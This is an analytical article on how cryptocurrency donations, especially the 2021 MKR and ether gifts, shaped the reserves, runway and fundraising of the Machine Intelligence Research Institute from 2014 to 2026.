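# MIRI's 2021 cryptocurrency donations and what they did to its finances

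## How MIRI was funded before 2021, and its first cryptocurrency gifts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its current name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry (edited by Leo, 2022). In May 2021, MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts worth just under $20 million in total (*Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). Both donors had given before, and MIRI had been accepting cryptocurrency for more than seven years.

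MIRI's research is mostly mathematics and computer science, and its subject is alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2017 it put its largest effort into a programme that it kept mostly unpublished. The programme sought a new foundation for AI systems that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers that underlies modern machine learning. In late 2019 MIRI expected its research team to reach 20 people by February 2020 (MIRI, 2019). A year later Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Some of its staff were leaving, and MIRI's leadership was looking for another plan.

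### Reserves, runway and the tax case for giving tokens

A charity's reserves are the money it holds at a given date. Its runway is how long those reserves would last with no new income, calculated by dividing them by its yearly spending. MIRI used to aim for a runway of one year, but raised its target to a year and a half because it had grown (MIRI 2017).

MIRI estimates its runway by dividing its cash in hand by the next year's budget. The runways calculated here are instead MIRI's net assets at the end of a year (what it owned minus what it owed) divided by its spending in that year. This method overstates the runway of an organisation whose spending is growing fast. The figures for net assets and spending come from Form 990, the public financial return that US charities file each year, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

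Much of the cryptocurrency that MIRI received before 2021 was ether (ETH), the currency of Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. US tax law gave people who had bought ether early and cheaply a reason to donate the tokens themselves instead of selling them and donating the cash. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guidance has treated virtual currency as property since 2014, so a holder who sells it for dollars must recognise any capital gain, according to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*. A holder who donates it to a charity reports no income, gain or loss, according to *What is virtual currency?*, a page from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS.

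Donors can also claim a deduction, which generally equals the market value of the tokens on the day of the gift, as Erb (2020) reported in *IRS Clarifies Tax Treatment For Virtual Currency Charitable Donations*. For tokens held a year or less, the deduction is limited to the purchase cost or the market value, whichever is lower, according to Kahn Litwin's *FAQs on Bitcoin and Taxes*.

Suppose a donor bought ether for $10,000 some years ago, it is now worth $1,000,000, and gains are taxed at 20 percent. If the donor sells it first, they pay $198,000 in tax on the $990,000 gain and have $802,000 left to give and deduct. If they give the ether directly, the charity can sell it and keep the full $1,000,000, and the donor deducts the same amount. Both the advantage of giving directly and the deduction grow as the price rises, so a donor who thinks the price will recover has a reason to wait.

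### From XRP to ether, 2014 to 2017

MIRI's first large cryptocurrency gift came from Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple and founded the early bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Late in 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, decided to accept XRP, Ripple's currency, alongside bitcoin. He wrote to McCaleb for advice and learned that McCaleb had already been thinking of donating. CoinDesk reported in January 2014, in *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, that the gift was worth about $500,000, the largest in MIRI's history at the exchange rate of the day.

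MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) valued the XRP at $525,000 in its accounts for the fundraising year from March 2013 to February 2014. That was nearly a third of the money MIRI raised in that period and about three quarters of its spending in 2013. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. MIRI received no institutional grants because it had only begun to apply for them.

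MIRI could not spend XRP on salaries. It converted some of the gift into dollars and bitcoin and kept a good part as an investment. Because it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio, it offered to sell some to its supporters (MIRI 2014). By 27 March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000. At those prices the whole holding would have been worth about $900,000, so MIRI had gained by waiting up to then, but keeping the XRP also left a small charity exposed to the price of one token. MIRI's tax return for 2014 shows a loss of $129,329 on asset sales, after a gain of $365,806 the year before. Both figures cover all assets, so we can only guess how much of either came from cryptocurrency.

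Three years later, on 30 May 2017, MIRI received a surprise donation of ether worth $1.01 million from an investor in Ethereum, as its *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) reported. The investor, who remains anonymous, also gave the larger of the two gifts of 2021. The 2017 donation was more than half of what MIRI had spent in 2016, and it took MIRI past its fundraising goal for the year. By the time the winter fundraiser opened, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million against a goal of $3 million. Without the ether, it would have raised about $2.15 million.

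That public fundraiser ran through the end of December 2017, with targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. MIRI based the targets on how fast it could hire while keeping a runway of a year and a half. It counted expected grants but not large one-off gifts, because MIRI thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls".

The campaign raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the top target. According to MIRI, 66 percent of this was in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the campaign. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251, both in cryptocurrency. The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley matched other people's gifts with $300,000, also in cryptocurrency.

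Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the total, or about $1.65 million. Hundreds of people gave to the campaign, but those three donors and the matching fund account for roughly $1.49 million of the cryptocurrency, about 90%.

### When prices fell

The next campaign, at the end of 2018, followed a steep fall in cryptocurrency prices. It raised $951,817 from 348 donors, nearly the same number as the year before, but only about 6 percent of the money (about $57,000) came from holders of cryptocurrency, which MIRI attributed to the lower prices. More than half of that $57,000 came through WeTrust Spring, a matching campaign run in ether. Its formula, which Buterin had helped devise, rewarded charities for the number of their donors as well as the amounts given. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations and over 91 percent of the matching pool, for a total of a little more than $31,000 in ether.

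Set the two campaigns side by side without the cryptocurrency, and 2017 comes to about $850,000 and 2018 to about $895,000. Ordinary giving held steady, even rose slightly. On these figures cryptocurrency accounts for the entire drop of $1.55 million. (The comparison is rough, since MIRI reported what was given in tokens for 2017 and what came from token holders for 2018.)

The 6 percent understates how much MIRI received from people with Ethereum fortunes that year, because it leaves out a gift larger than the whole campaign. In the summer, MIRI (2018) had announced $1.02 million from a donor it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who gave through a tax-advantaged fund for Canadian supporters. MIRI did not say whether the gift was in ether. Some people who had grown rich on tokens therefore still gave after prices dropped, but there were fewer of them, and MIRI could not predict when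 they would give.

MIRI spent its 2017 surplus largely on recurring expenses, including salaries, which are hard to cut when the price of ether falls. MIRI (2018) told donors that the extra money went into eight all-expenses-paid workshops for potential recruits, a bigger summer internship programme, higher salaries for new and existing staff, and more freedom in choosing and renovating offices. The windfall raised MIRI's expected 2018 spending from $2.8 million to about $3.5 million, the amount it had provisionally planned for 2019, so it mostly brought planned growth forward by a year.

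MIRI's spending reached $6.05 million in 2019, above the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had projected a year earlier. Its fundraiser that December raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists the price of cryptocurrency, particularly ether, as the first explanation. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before giving again. This is the clearest evidence that token prices affected when people gave, because it comes from the donors and not from a correlation between two years.

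It is one of eight explanations, however, and MIRI did not know how much weight each deserved. Donors also complained that they could not judge research they were not allowed to see. A change in US tax law had altered the timing of charitable gifts in general, and there were fewer matching schemes than in 2018. MIRI also noted that between one and four large donors usually determined how much a campaign raised. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, which could have been bad luck.

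### Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, and the money that never came from Ben Delo

While MIRI's cryptocurrency income rose and fell, Open Philanthropy was becoming its main source of support. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research agenda, then $3.75 million over three years, as described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). In February 2019 it added a two-year grant, which later came to $2,652,500.

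Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, giving $7,703,750 over two years for general support. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. When MIRI (2020) announced the grant in April, it calculated that this money and the remainder of the 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or about 60 percent of its expected budgets.

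MIRI traced part of this money to cryptocurrency too. Its announcement said that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The first figure matches the $6,243,750 listed on the grant page of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). Karnofsky (2019) had announced the partnership in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, which said that Delo would at first provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute.

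None of Delo's money arrived. At the start of October 2020, US authorities brought charges against BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* (2020) notes. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan. In an update to the original post, Karnofsky states that Open Philanthropy "has never received any funding from Ben Delo". Because it expected the money, it had told a few grantees that the partnership was paying part of their grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna ended up paying for everything. MIRI updated its own announcement to say that other funders had covered the sum. The size of the grant did not change, but the $1.46 million does not count as cryptocurrency income for MIRI.

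### The position at the end of 2020

The table gives MIRI's finances over these five years, with figures from ProPublica. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Runway in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 2.4 |
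| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 1.2 |

Net assets tripled between 2016 and 2020, while spending more than quadrupled. The peak of 3.6 years at the end of 2017 is partly an effect of the method, because at MIRI's 2018 spending the same reserves would have lasted about 2.1 years, but the decline after that is real. Even in 2020, when it received the largest grant in its history, MIRI took in only $124,200 more than it spent. Its net assets rose by about $938,000, and most of the difference is presumably a rise in the value of investments it still held, which Form 990 doesn't count as revenue.

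MIRI closed 2020 with $9,558,726, about 1.2 years of runway, which was less than the year and a half it had wanted since 2017. It held no fundraiser that winter, so its disappointing 2019 fundraiser was the last before the 2021 gifts. MIRI said that support had already been strong and that it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million would cover much of that, leaving $1.6 million to $3.1 million to come from other donors or reserves.

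## The two gifts of May 2021

MIRI announced both gifts on 13 May 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin had unexpectedly sent 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. Together the gifts came to $19,970,988, a little over twice MIRI's net assets at the end of 2020 and about 2.6 times its spending that year.

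The anonymous gift was the largest MIRI had ever received, about double Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. Buterin's gift was the third largest, behind that grant. MIRI also called the anonymous donor its largest supporter ever. The donor had given more than Open Philanthropy, whose grants from 2016 to 2020 total about $14.6 million.

### The MKR and the limit on spending it

MKR, the governance token of MakerDAO, is closer to a share in a lending business than to a currency. MakerDAO is a project on Ethereum that issues a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar. People borrow the stablecoin by locking up other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. MKR holders vote on the rules, such as which assets borrowers may pledge and what interest they pay. They also bear losses when the pledged assets no longer cover the loans, because the system then creates and sells new MKR to fill the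 gap, which dilutes their holdings.

MIRI received an average of $5,195.88 per token. It did not give the date of the sale, but the price is about 18 percent below the token's record of $6,339.02, which CoinMarketCap's *Maker price* dates to 3 May 2021. MKR had traded at $584.08 at the start of that year, according to CoinTracking's *Maker (MKR)*, so the 3,001 tokens were then worth about $1.75 million. Nearly nine tenths of the gift's dollar value came from the rise in price over less than five months.

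The donor limited when MIRI could spend the money. MIRI could use at most $2.5 million of it in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI mentioned no conditions on what the money could be used for, and no conditions at all on Buterin's ether.

In its newsletter, MIRI compared the restricted gift to a multi-year grant. The donor paid once, but the gift worked like a five-year grant, with four instalments of 16 percent and a last one of 36 percent. It was safer than most grants because MIRI had all the dollars at the outset and nobody had to approve the later instalments. A funder who pays year by year can run out of money or change its mind, and MIRI had recently not received $1.46 million that Ben Delo had promised.

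The yearly limit of $2.5 million fell within the $1.6 million to $3.1 million that MIRI still needed to raise for 2021. Without the limit, the MKR alone could have covered at least two years of spending at the level planned for 2021. MIRI did not explain why the donor wanted the restriction, but it made it harder for MIRI to quickly take on larger recurring costs, as it had after the 2017 windfall.

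### Two accounts of the anonymous donor

MIRI has given conflicting accounts of whether this donor also gave in 2017. In the announcement, MIRI wrote that the donor had given it $1.01 million in ether that year. But the list of top contributors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave "in 2018 and 2021" and "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2017".

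If the 2021 entry refers to the MKR, the two accounts cannot both be right. The anonymous gifts of 2017 and 2018 were nearly the same size, so they would have been easy to confuse in either account. The announcement dates from the time of the gift and gives the amount and currency. The contributor list is a later summary, but MIRI had more time to correct it. Neither page settles the matter, and only the announcement links the 2017 and 2021 donors. Both accounts agree that the donor had given to MIRI before.

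### Where Buterin's ether came from

Buterin's gift to MIRI was one of several he made on 12 May 2021. Stockhead's *Vitalik Buterin strikes back at doggy coins with $80m rugpull* (2021) reproduced a list of them that Hudson Jameson compiled that day. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, received 13,292 ETH. MIRI received 1,050 ETH, and the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on longer lives, received 1,000. The Charter Cities Institute and CryptoRelief, a Covid relief fund for India, received 500 each. These gifts totaled 16,342 ETH, of which GiveWell received 81 percent and MIRI about 6 percent.

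People often connect these gifts with Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency. Its makers had sent half of all SHIB to Buterin's public address without asking him. They described those tokens as "burned", meaning permanently out of circulation, because they assumed he would never sell them. The makers of two imitations, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, did much the same.

MIRI received ether and no SHIB. It is harder to establish whether Buterin got that ether by selling SHIB, because he raised money from the joke coins in two ways, both through Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a program on Ethereum. Traders on Uniswap swap one token for another through a shared pool of both. Anyone who adds tokens to a pool receives liquidity tokens, which entitle the holder to withdraw a share of whatever the pool contains.

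According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*, Buterin sold 660 billion SHIB and some of the other two coins, and withdrew 13,291 ETH from Uniswap pools. Together, the sales and the withdrawal produced 15,719 ETH, so only 2,428 ETH, or about 15 percent, came from selling the three coins.

The ether that Buterin withdrew came indirectly from SHIB. A post quoted by Stockhead said SHIB's makers had sent him more than 90 percent of their pool's liquidity tokens, as well as half the coins. When he redeemed the tokens, the pool's ether fell from about 14,000 to 900, a drop that roughly matches the amount he withdrew.

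ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Dumps Dogecoin Clone Tokens* (2021) reported that GiveWell, the Methuselah Foundation and MIRI received the proceeds of his token sales. That cannot be right for all of their ether, because GiveWell's gift alone was more than five times what the sales brought in. It was, however, within one ETH of the amount Buterin took out of the pools. If he passed that ether straight to GiveWell, the other four gifts, 3,050 ETH in all, came from the 2,428 ETH of sales plus some 620 ETH that he already had. (He owned about 333,500 ETH at the time.)

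This reading of the totals is plausible, but units of ether in one wallet are interchangeable, so the totals cannot show whether MIRI's 1,050 ETH came from coin sales, the pools or Buterin's own savings. The joke coins brought him 96 percent as much ether as he gave away that day, so they probably paid for most of his giving overall.

### Whether effective altruists prompted the gift

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members had noticed Buterin's SHIB before he sold any, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* describes what they did. Between 7 and 10 May, Greg Colbourn suggested in a Facebook group that someone ask Buterin to cash out about a billion dollars for the movement's causes. Luke Cockerham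 warned against asking on Twitter, because other traders would see that a huge sale might be coming. Another member wrote to Buterin's father, who replied noncommittally. Buterin began selling on 12 May.

The post's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The evidence shows that people tried to reach Buterin and that he acted a few days later, but not that a message reached him or changed his mind. The post's author had no connection to the people involved. Colbourn, who was connected to them, was unsure whether the group could claim credit and wrote only that "we might well have had some influence".

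In an interview recorded in early 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Buterin said that he fully identified as an effective altruist when he got the SHIB. He had absorbed the ideas online, from GiveWell, the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. He described his donations as "a pretty broad spray across a bunch of things", with the largest share going to global public health, and contrasted this with the strong focus on AI among effective altruists in Berkeley. He said his general approach to charity was to follow every philosophy of giving halfway at the same time.

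That description fits the figures, in which MIRI is one modest recipient among several. It also makes outside prompting less necessary to explain the gift to MIRI. Buterin had supported MIRI since at least 2017, and in the interview he counted the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, among his influences. The Facebook group may still have affected the timing or the scale of what he did with the SHIB. Buterin has said he hurried because he thought the coins could lose 90 percent of their value overnight and because the relief fund for the emergency in India needed money at once. The forum discussion has no bearing on the anonymous MKR donor.

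### What the tokens would have been worth

MIRI valued Buterin's ether at $4,169.68 per token. Convex Trade's *Ethereum in 2021* lists a high of $4,168.70 for that month, so the gift arrived at almost exactly the peak. A week later, on 19 May, ether fell to $1,892.83 (CF Benchmarks, 2021). At that price the 1,050 ETH would have been worth $1.99 million, less than half their value on the day of the gift. Ether ended the month at $2,714.95, which would have made the gift worth $2.85 million.

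Ether then recovered, reaching $4,812.09 on 8 November before falling again. Selling Buterin's gift that day would have raised $5.05 million, about $675,000 more than it was worth in May.

The table shows what both gifts would have been worth if MIRI had kept every token. The values are calculated from year-end prices in the MKR record already mentioned and CoinTracking's *Ethereum (ETH) Price in USD*, and from May 2026 prices. The ether price for May 27 is from Hostetler's *Current price of Ethereum for May 27, 2026* (2026), and the MKR price for May 28 is from Baselight's *Maker drops to 90-day low of $1,524 amid steady DeFi decline* (2026). The first row instead gives what MIRI received for the MKR and the value it reported for the ether, because its announcement does not give a sale price for the ether.

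| Date | MKR price | 3,001 MKR | ETH price | 1,050 ETH | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, as announced | $5,195.88 | $15.59M | $4,169.68 | $4.38M | $19.97M |
| End of 2021 | $2,343.11 | $7.03M | $3,693.46 | $3.88M | $10.91M |
| End of 2022 | $507.64 | $1.52M | $1,194.31 | $1.25M | $2.78M |
| End of 2023 | $1,723.61 | $5.17M | $2,291.30 | $2.41M | $7.58M |
| End of 2024 | $1,494.66 | $4.49M | $3,345.69 | $3.51M | $8.00M |
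| Late May 2026 | $1,523.89 | $4.57M | $2,071.71 | $2.18M | $6.75M |

If MIRI had kept the coins, the MKR would have lost 90 percent of its value by the end of 2022 and the ether 71 percent. The two gifts together would have been worth 14 percent of the announced total, a loss of about $17.2 million, more than twice what MIRI spent in 2020. MKR later regained some of its value, but every year-end price in the table is less than half the price MIRI got.

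The last MKR figure is a paper value, because an owner who tried to sell 3,001 MKR would probably push the price down well before finishing. MakerDAO has since rebranded the token as Sky, and CoinMarketCap shows only about $332,000 of daily trading in the old one.

MIRI had a reason to consider keeping some of the tokens, because it could not spend the final $5,592,829 of the gift until 2025. It had also kept much of Jed McCaleb's XRP as an investment in 2014. The restricted part of the gift corresponds to about 1,076 MKR, which would have been worth about $1.6 million at the price on the last day of 2024.

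MIRI had salaries to pay in dollars, and by selling the MKR it fixed the value of all five instalments before the market fell. Nobody could have known in May 2021 that the market would fall, and a charity that received 3,001 MKR on 1 January and sold them at once would have missed a ninefold rise.

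## MIRI's reserves and fundraising from 2021 to 2026

By the end of 2021 MIRI had sold Buterin's ether as well as the MKR, so the price of ether could from then on affect its finances only through its donors. Its year-end balance sheet, as reproduced by the charity-data site Intellispect, lists $17.2 million in cash, $12.0 million in publicly traded securities and $126,637 in "other securities". The last figure matches, to the dollar, the cryptocurrency listed a year later in MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2023, which consisted of lumens (the currency of the Stellar payment network) and $552 of XRP.

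The table uses audited figures for 2022 to 2025. The 2022 figures come from the report just mentioned, those for 2023 and 2024 from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024, and those for 2025 from its *Financial Statements* for that year. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Form 990, as collected by ProPublica. Runway is calculated as before.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Runway in years |
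|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | −$490,936 | $5,361,805 | $23,759,962 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | $2,974,646 | $7,076,706 | $19,657,902 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | $2,065,433 | $6,481,120 | $15,242,215 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 | 1.6 |

In the audited accounts, MIRI's income includes changes in the value of investments it still holds. Form 990 excludes these changes, so MIRI's form for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), gives an income of only $1,534,913.

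MIRI's net assets rose by $20.05 million in 2021, almost exactly the value of the two gifts. Apart from the gifts, MIRI took in about $5.6 million that year and spent $6.8 million, and a rise in the value of its investments presumably covered the difference. Some of the $5.6 million probably came from Open Philanthropy, because its two-year grant of 2020 was larger than all the contributions MIRI recorded that year. The grant helped cover MIRI's spending in 2021, and MIRI entered 2022 with about the full value of the two gifts unspent.

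Over the next four years, MIRI's net assets fell by $17.2 million. The largest drop, $5.85 million, came in 2022, even though MIRI spent less that year than in any other year in the table. Its income was negative because its investments in securities lost $2,137,630, about 18 percent of their value at the start of the year, while donors gave $1.6 million. Markets then recovered, and MIRI's investments earned $4.75 million from 2023 to 2025.

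In 2023 and 2024 MIRI earned more from its investments than it received from donors. Contributions and grants fell to $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. Most of the 2023 money was restricted, apparently to AI Impacts, a research project whose funds MIRI held. Unrestricted donations came to about $280,000 that year, or 4 percent of MIRI's spending.

### The release of the restricted gift

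Audited accounts divide a charity's net assets into money with and without donor restrictions. Each year MIRI moved $2.5 million of the MKR gift from restricted to unrestricted, whether or not it needed the money. The table shows both balances beside the following year's spending. The restricted balance for 2021 is calculated as the 2022 balance plus $2.5 million.

| End of year | Time-restricted | Unrestricted | Spending in the next year |
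|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,585,297 | $15,643,956 | $5,361,805 |
| 2022 | $11,085,297 | $12,179,950 | $7,076,706 |
| 2023 | $8,585,297 | $10,650,335 | $6,481,120 |
| 2024 | $6,085,297 | $8,990,523 | $7,655,642 |
| 2025 | $0 | $12,174,552 | |

The last instalment, released in 2025, was $6,085,297, which was $492,468 more than the $5,592,829 MIRI had told donors to expect. Adding the four earlier instalments gives an original gift of $16,085,297, although MIRI sold the tokens for only $15,592,829.

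Accounting rules probably explain the gap. MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its market value on arrival and books a gain or loss when it sells. A gift of $16,085,297 is about $5,360 per MKR, so the price would have fallen by 3 percent between the donation and the sale. MIRI's 2021 tax return shows a loss of $495,133 on asset sales, within $2,665 of the calculated loss.

Two other lines of the return are consistent with this. MIRI reported $20,584,938 in noncash gifts for 2021. The MKR at its higher value and Buterin's ether account for $20,463,456 of that, leaving a plausible $121,482 for everything else. Restricted net assets at the end of the year were $13,968,747, so $383,450 would have belonged to AI Impacts and other projects, compared with $494,715 a year later. The explanation still rests on a calculation from later balances, but it matches the reported loss so closely that coincidence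 is unlikely.

If the MKR accounts for nearly all of the loss, MIRI must have sold the ether for about what it was worth when it arrived, unless gains on other assets offset a loss on the ether. Selling at the 19 May price would have lost about $2.4 million, so MIRI probably sold within days of the gift or waited until the price recovered later that year.

### Whether the yearly limit restrained spending

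The donor's limit did not restrain MIRI, because MIRI never ran short of unrestricted money while restricted money sat unused. At the end of every year from 2021 to 2024, its unrestricted money alone exceeded its spending in the following year. The margin was smallest at the end of 2024, when MIRI had $8.99 million in unrestricted money and went on to spend $7.66 million in 2025. The rest of the gift also became available in 2025.

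Without the instalments released from the MKR donation, MIRI would still have had about $3.2 million in unrestricted funds at the end of 2023, but that balance would have turned negative during 2024.

There is little sign that the limit influenced MIRI's plans, for example by discouraging it from hiring a large team in 2021. MIRI was already winding down its main research programme when the gift arrived, and it later included the restricted money when it calculated its runway.

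In 2025 MIRI spent $3.1 million more than it took in. Its unrestricted net assets still rose by about $3.2 million because the releases added money it had received in 2021, so the accounts are easy to misread as showing a surplus.

### What MIRI's reserves would have been without the gifts

A crude estimate of the gifts' effect subtracts their $19.97 million from each year's net assets and leaves everything else unchanged. By that estimate, MIRI's net assets without the gifts would have been $9.6 million at the end of 2021, $3.8 million at the end of 2022, and negative $313,000 at the end of 2023.

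MIRI's investment results have little effect on the date. Without the gifts, MIRI would have had less money in the market, so it would have lost less in 2022 and gained less in 2023. Leaving out both years' investment results turns the deficit of $313,000 into a surplus of $286,000. At MIRI's rate of spending, that moves the date by about a month, from mid-December 2023 to mid-January 2024.

How MIRI would have behaved is a much bigger uncertainty. A charity with $3.8 million in reserves and few donations coming in wouldn't plan to spend $7.1 million the next year. MIRI's runway at the end of 2022 would have been about 0.7 years, less than half the 1.5 years it had aimed for in 2017, so it would have had to start raising money or cutting costs well before the money ran out. The best of its last three fundraisers had raised $2.5 million, which suggests that a public appeal alone wouldn't have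 covered the shortfall.

Without the gifts, other donors might have given more. Open Philanthropy had supported MIRI every year or two since 2016, and people who saw $20 million or more in MIRI's accounts had good reason to give elsewhere. The low donations of 2022 to 2024 may therefore be partly a result of the gifts. If so, subtracting the gifts from MIRI's finances exaggerates how much MIRI depended on them. A safer conclusion is that the gifts spared MIRI from having to choose between asking for money and shrinking in 2022 or 2023.

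### Five winters without a fundraiser

MIRI held no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. It planned one for the end of 2024 but dropped the idea because it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024). By then it had raised its reserve target to at least two years. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million and to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. It ended 2024 with $15.2 million and spent $7.7 million in 2025, a rate at which the reserves would have lasted almost exactly two years.

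MIRI credited this to major support in both 2020 and 2021, and to its decision to scale back alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. In rough terms, the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 brought in $20 million, and Open Philanthropy's grant brought in $7.7 million. If MIRI had kept spending at its 2020 level through 2024, it would have spent about $5.1 million more than it did. The gifts were therefore the largest of the three factors, but without the cuts MIRI would have missed its two-year target in 2024.

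The pause left MIRI unsure who its donors were and how many of its 2019 supporters would pay for its new work. In 2023 it had begun to move from research to warning the public and policymakers about AI. Its spending on outreach rose from $193,521 in 2022 to $3.8 million in 2025. Research spending, which includes most of its work on policy, fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $1.8 million in 2025. MIRI spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024.

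At the end of 2021, an annual review of AI safety charities for donors put MIRI's runway at a little over five years and attributed it to the cryptocurrency gifts. The reviewer thought well of MIRI's past research but found its current work very hard to evaluate because MIRI published little of it.

In 2024 Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what MIRI had done in the past twelve months with 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets. The asset figure is right for the end of 2023, but the payroll figure is probably too low. MIRI reported 31 employees for 2021 and 28 for 2024. Its tax return for 2022 lists 11 people, three of them unpaid directors, but such lists leave out most ordinary staff.

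A member of MIRI's communications team replied that the change of strategy had taken up much of the year, which made 2024 look quieter from outside. The staff member said MIRI had set up a team for technical research on AI policy and another for communications, and was putting most of its communications effort into long projects that it would announce later, but did not say whether MIRI needed more money.

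### The 2025 appeal

The largest of those projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's spending on advertising rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, and it took in $377,593 from book sales and royalties. According to MIRI (2025), producing and promoting the book cost far more than the book earned.

In December 2025 MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing, and its central estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million. At that rate, two years of reserves would require $16 million. The $10 million would have lasted a year and a quarter, about the same runway as MIRI had at the end of 2020, before the two gifts.

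The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for other donors to give. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million.

Some readers of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what each project had cost. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI published no such list mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects that would each probably fail, rather than because of secrecy about research. The employee said MIRI was looking for donors who accepted that, and that those who wanted to pay for a specific, measurable result should give less to MIRI. When pressed for examples, the employee counted MIRI's earlier mathematical research and the book as clear successes, and said the big research push that ended around 2020 had been a good bet but had produced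 essentially nothing.

One critic objected that other charities with equally varied projects still have to answer such questions before they get funding. The objection has some force, because MIRI's reserves came largely from a few people who gave without a public appeal. An organisation with such donors can turn away others who want detailed accounts, at least until its reserves run low.

The fundraiser brought in $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. They gave $514,853 before 25 December and the rest in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day. The full matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, about 57 percent of the target. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI called it the largest fundraiser in its history.

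That is true only if the matching grant is counted. In 2017 donors gave about $2.2 million, excluding matching funds. The number of donors was nearly the same in both campaigns, but most of the 2017 money was in cryptocurrency. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, though returning donors gave 62 percent of the money.

### Weak crypto markets and the gifts of early 2026

MIRI suggested in a footnote that the fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced giving from people with crypto fortunes, who had given generously in boom years. This fits what happened in 2018 and 2019. The audited accounts record only $118,510 in donated cryptocurrency for all of 2025, less than 7 percent of the fundraiser's total even if all of it arrived in December. This figure excludes donations from people who sold their tokens first or gave through a fund that did.

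Low prices cannot be the whole explanation, however. MIRI recorded $9,582 in donated cryptocurrency in 2023 and $9,998 in 2024, even though the price of ether rose in both years. It ran no fundraising campaign in either year, which may have mattered more than cryptocurrency prices.

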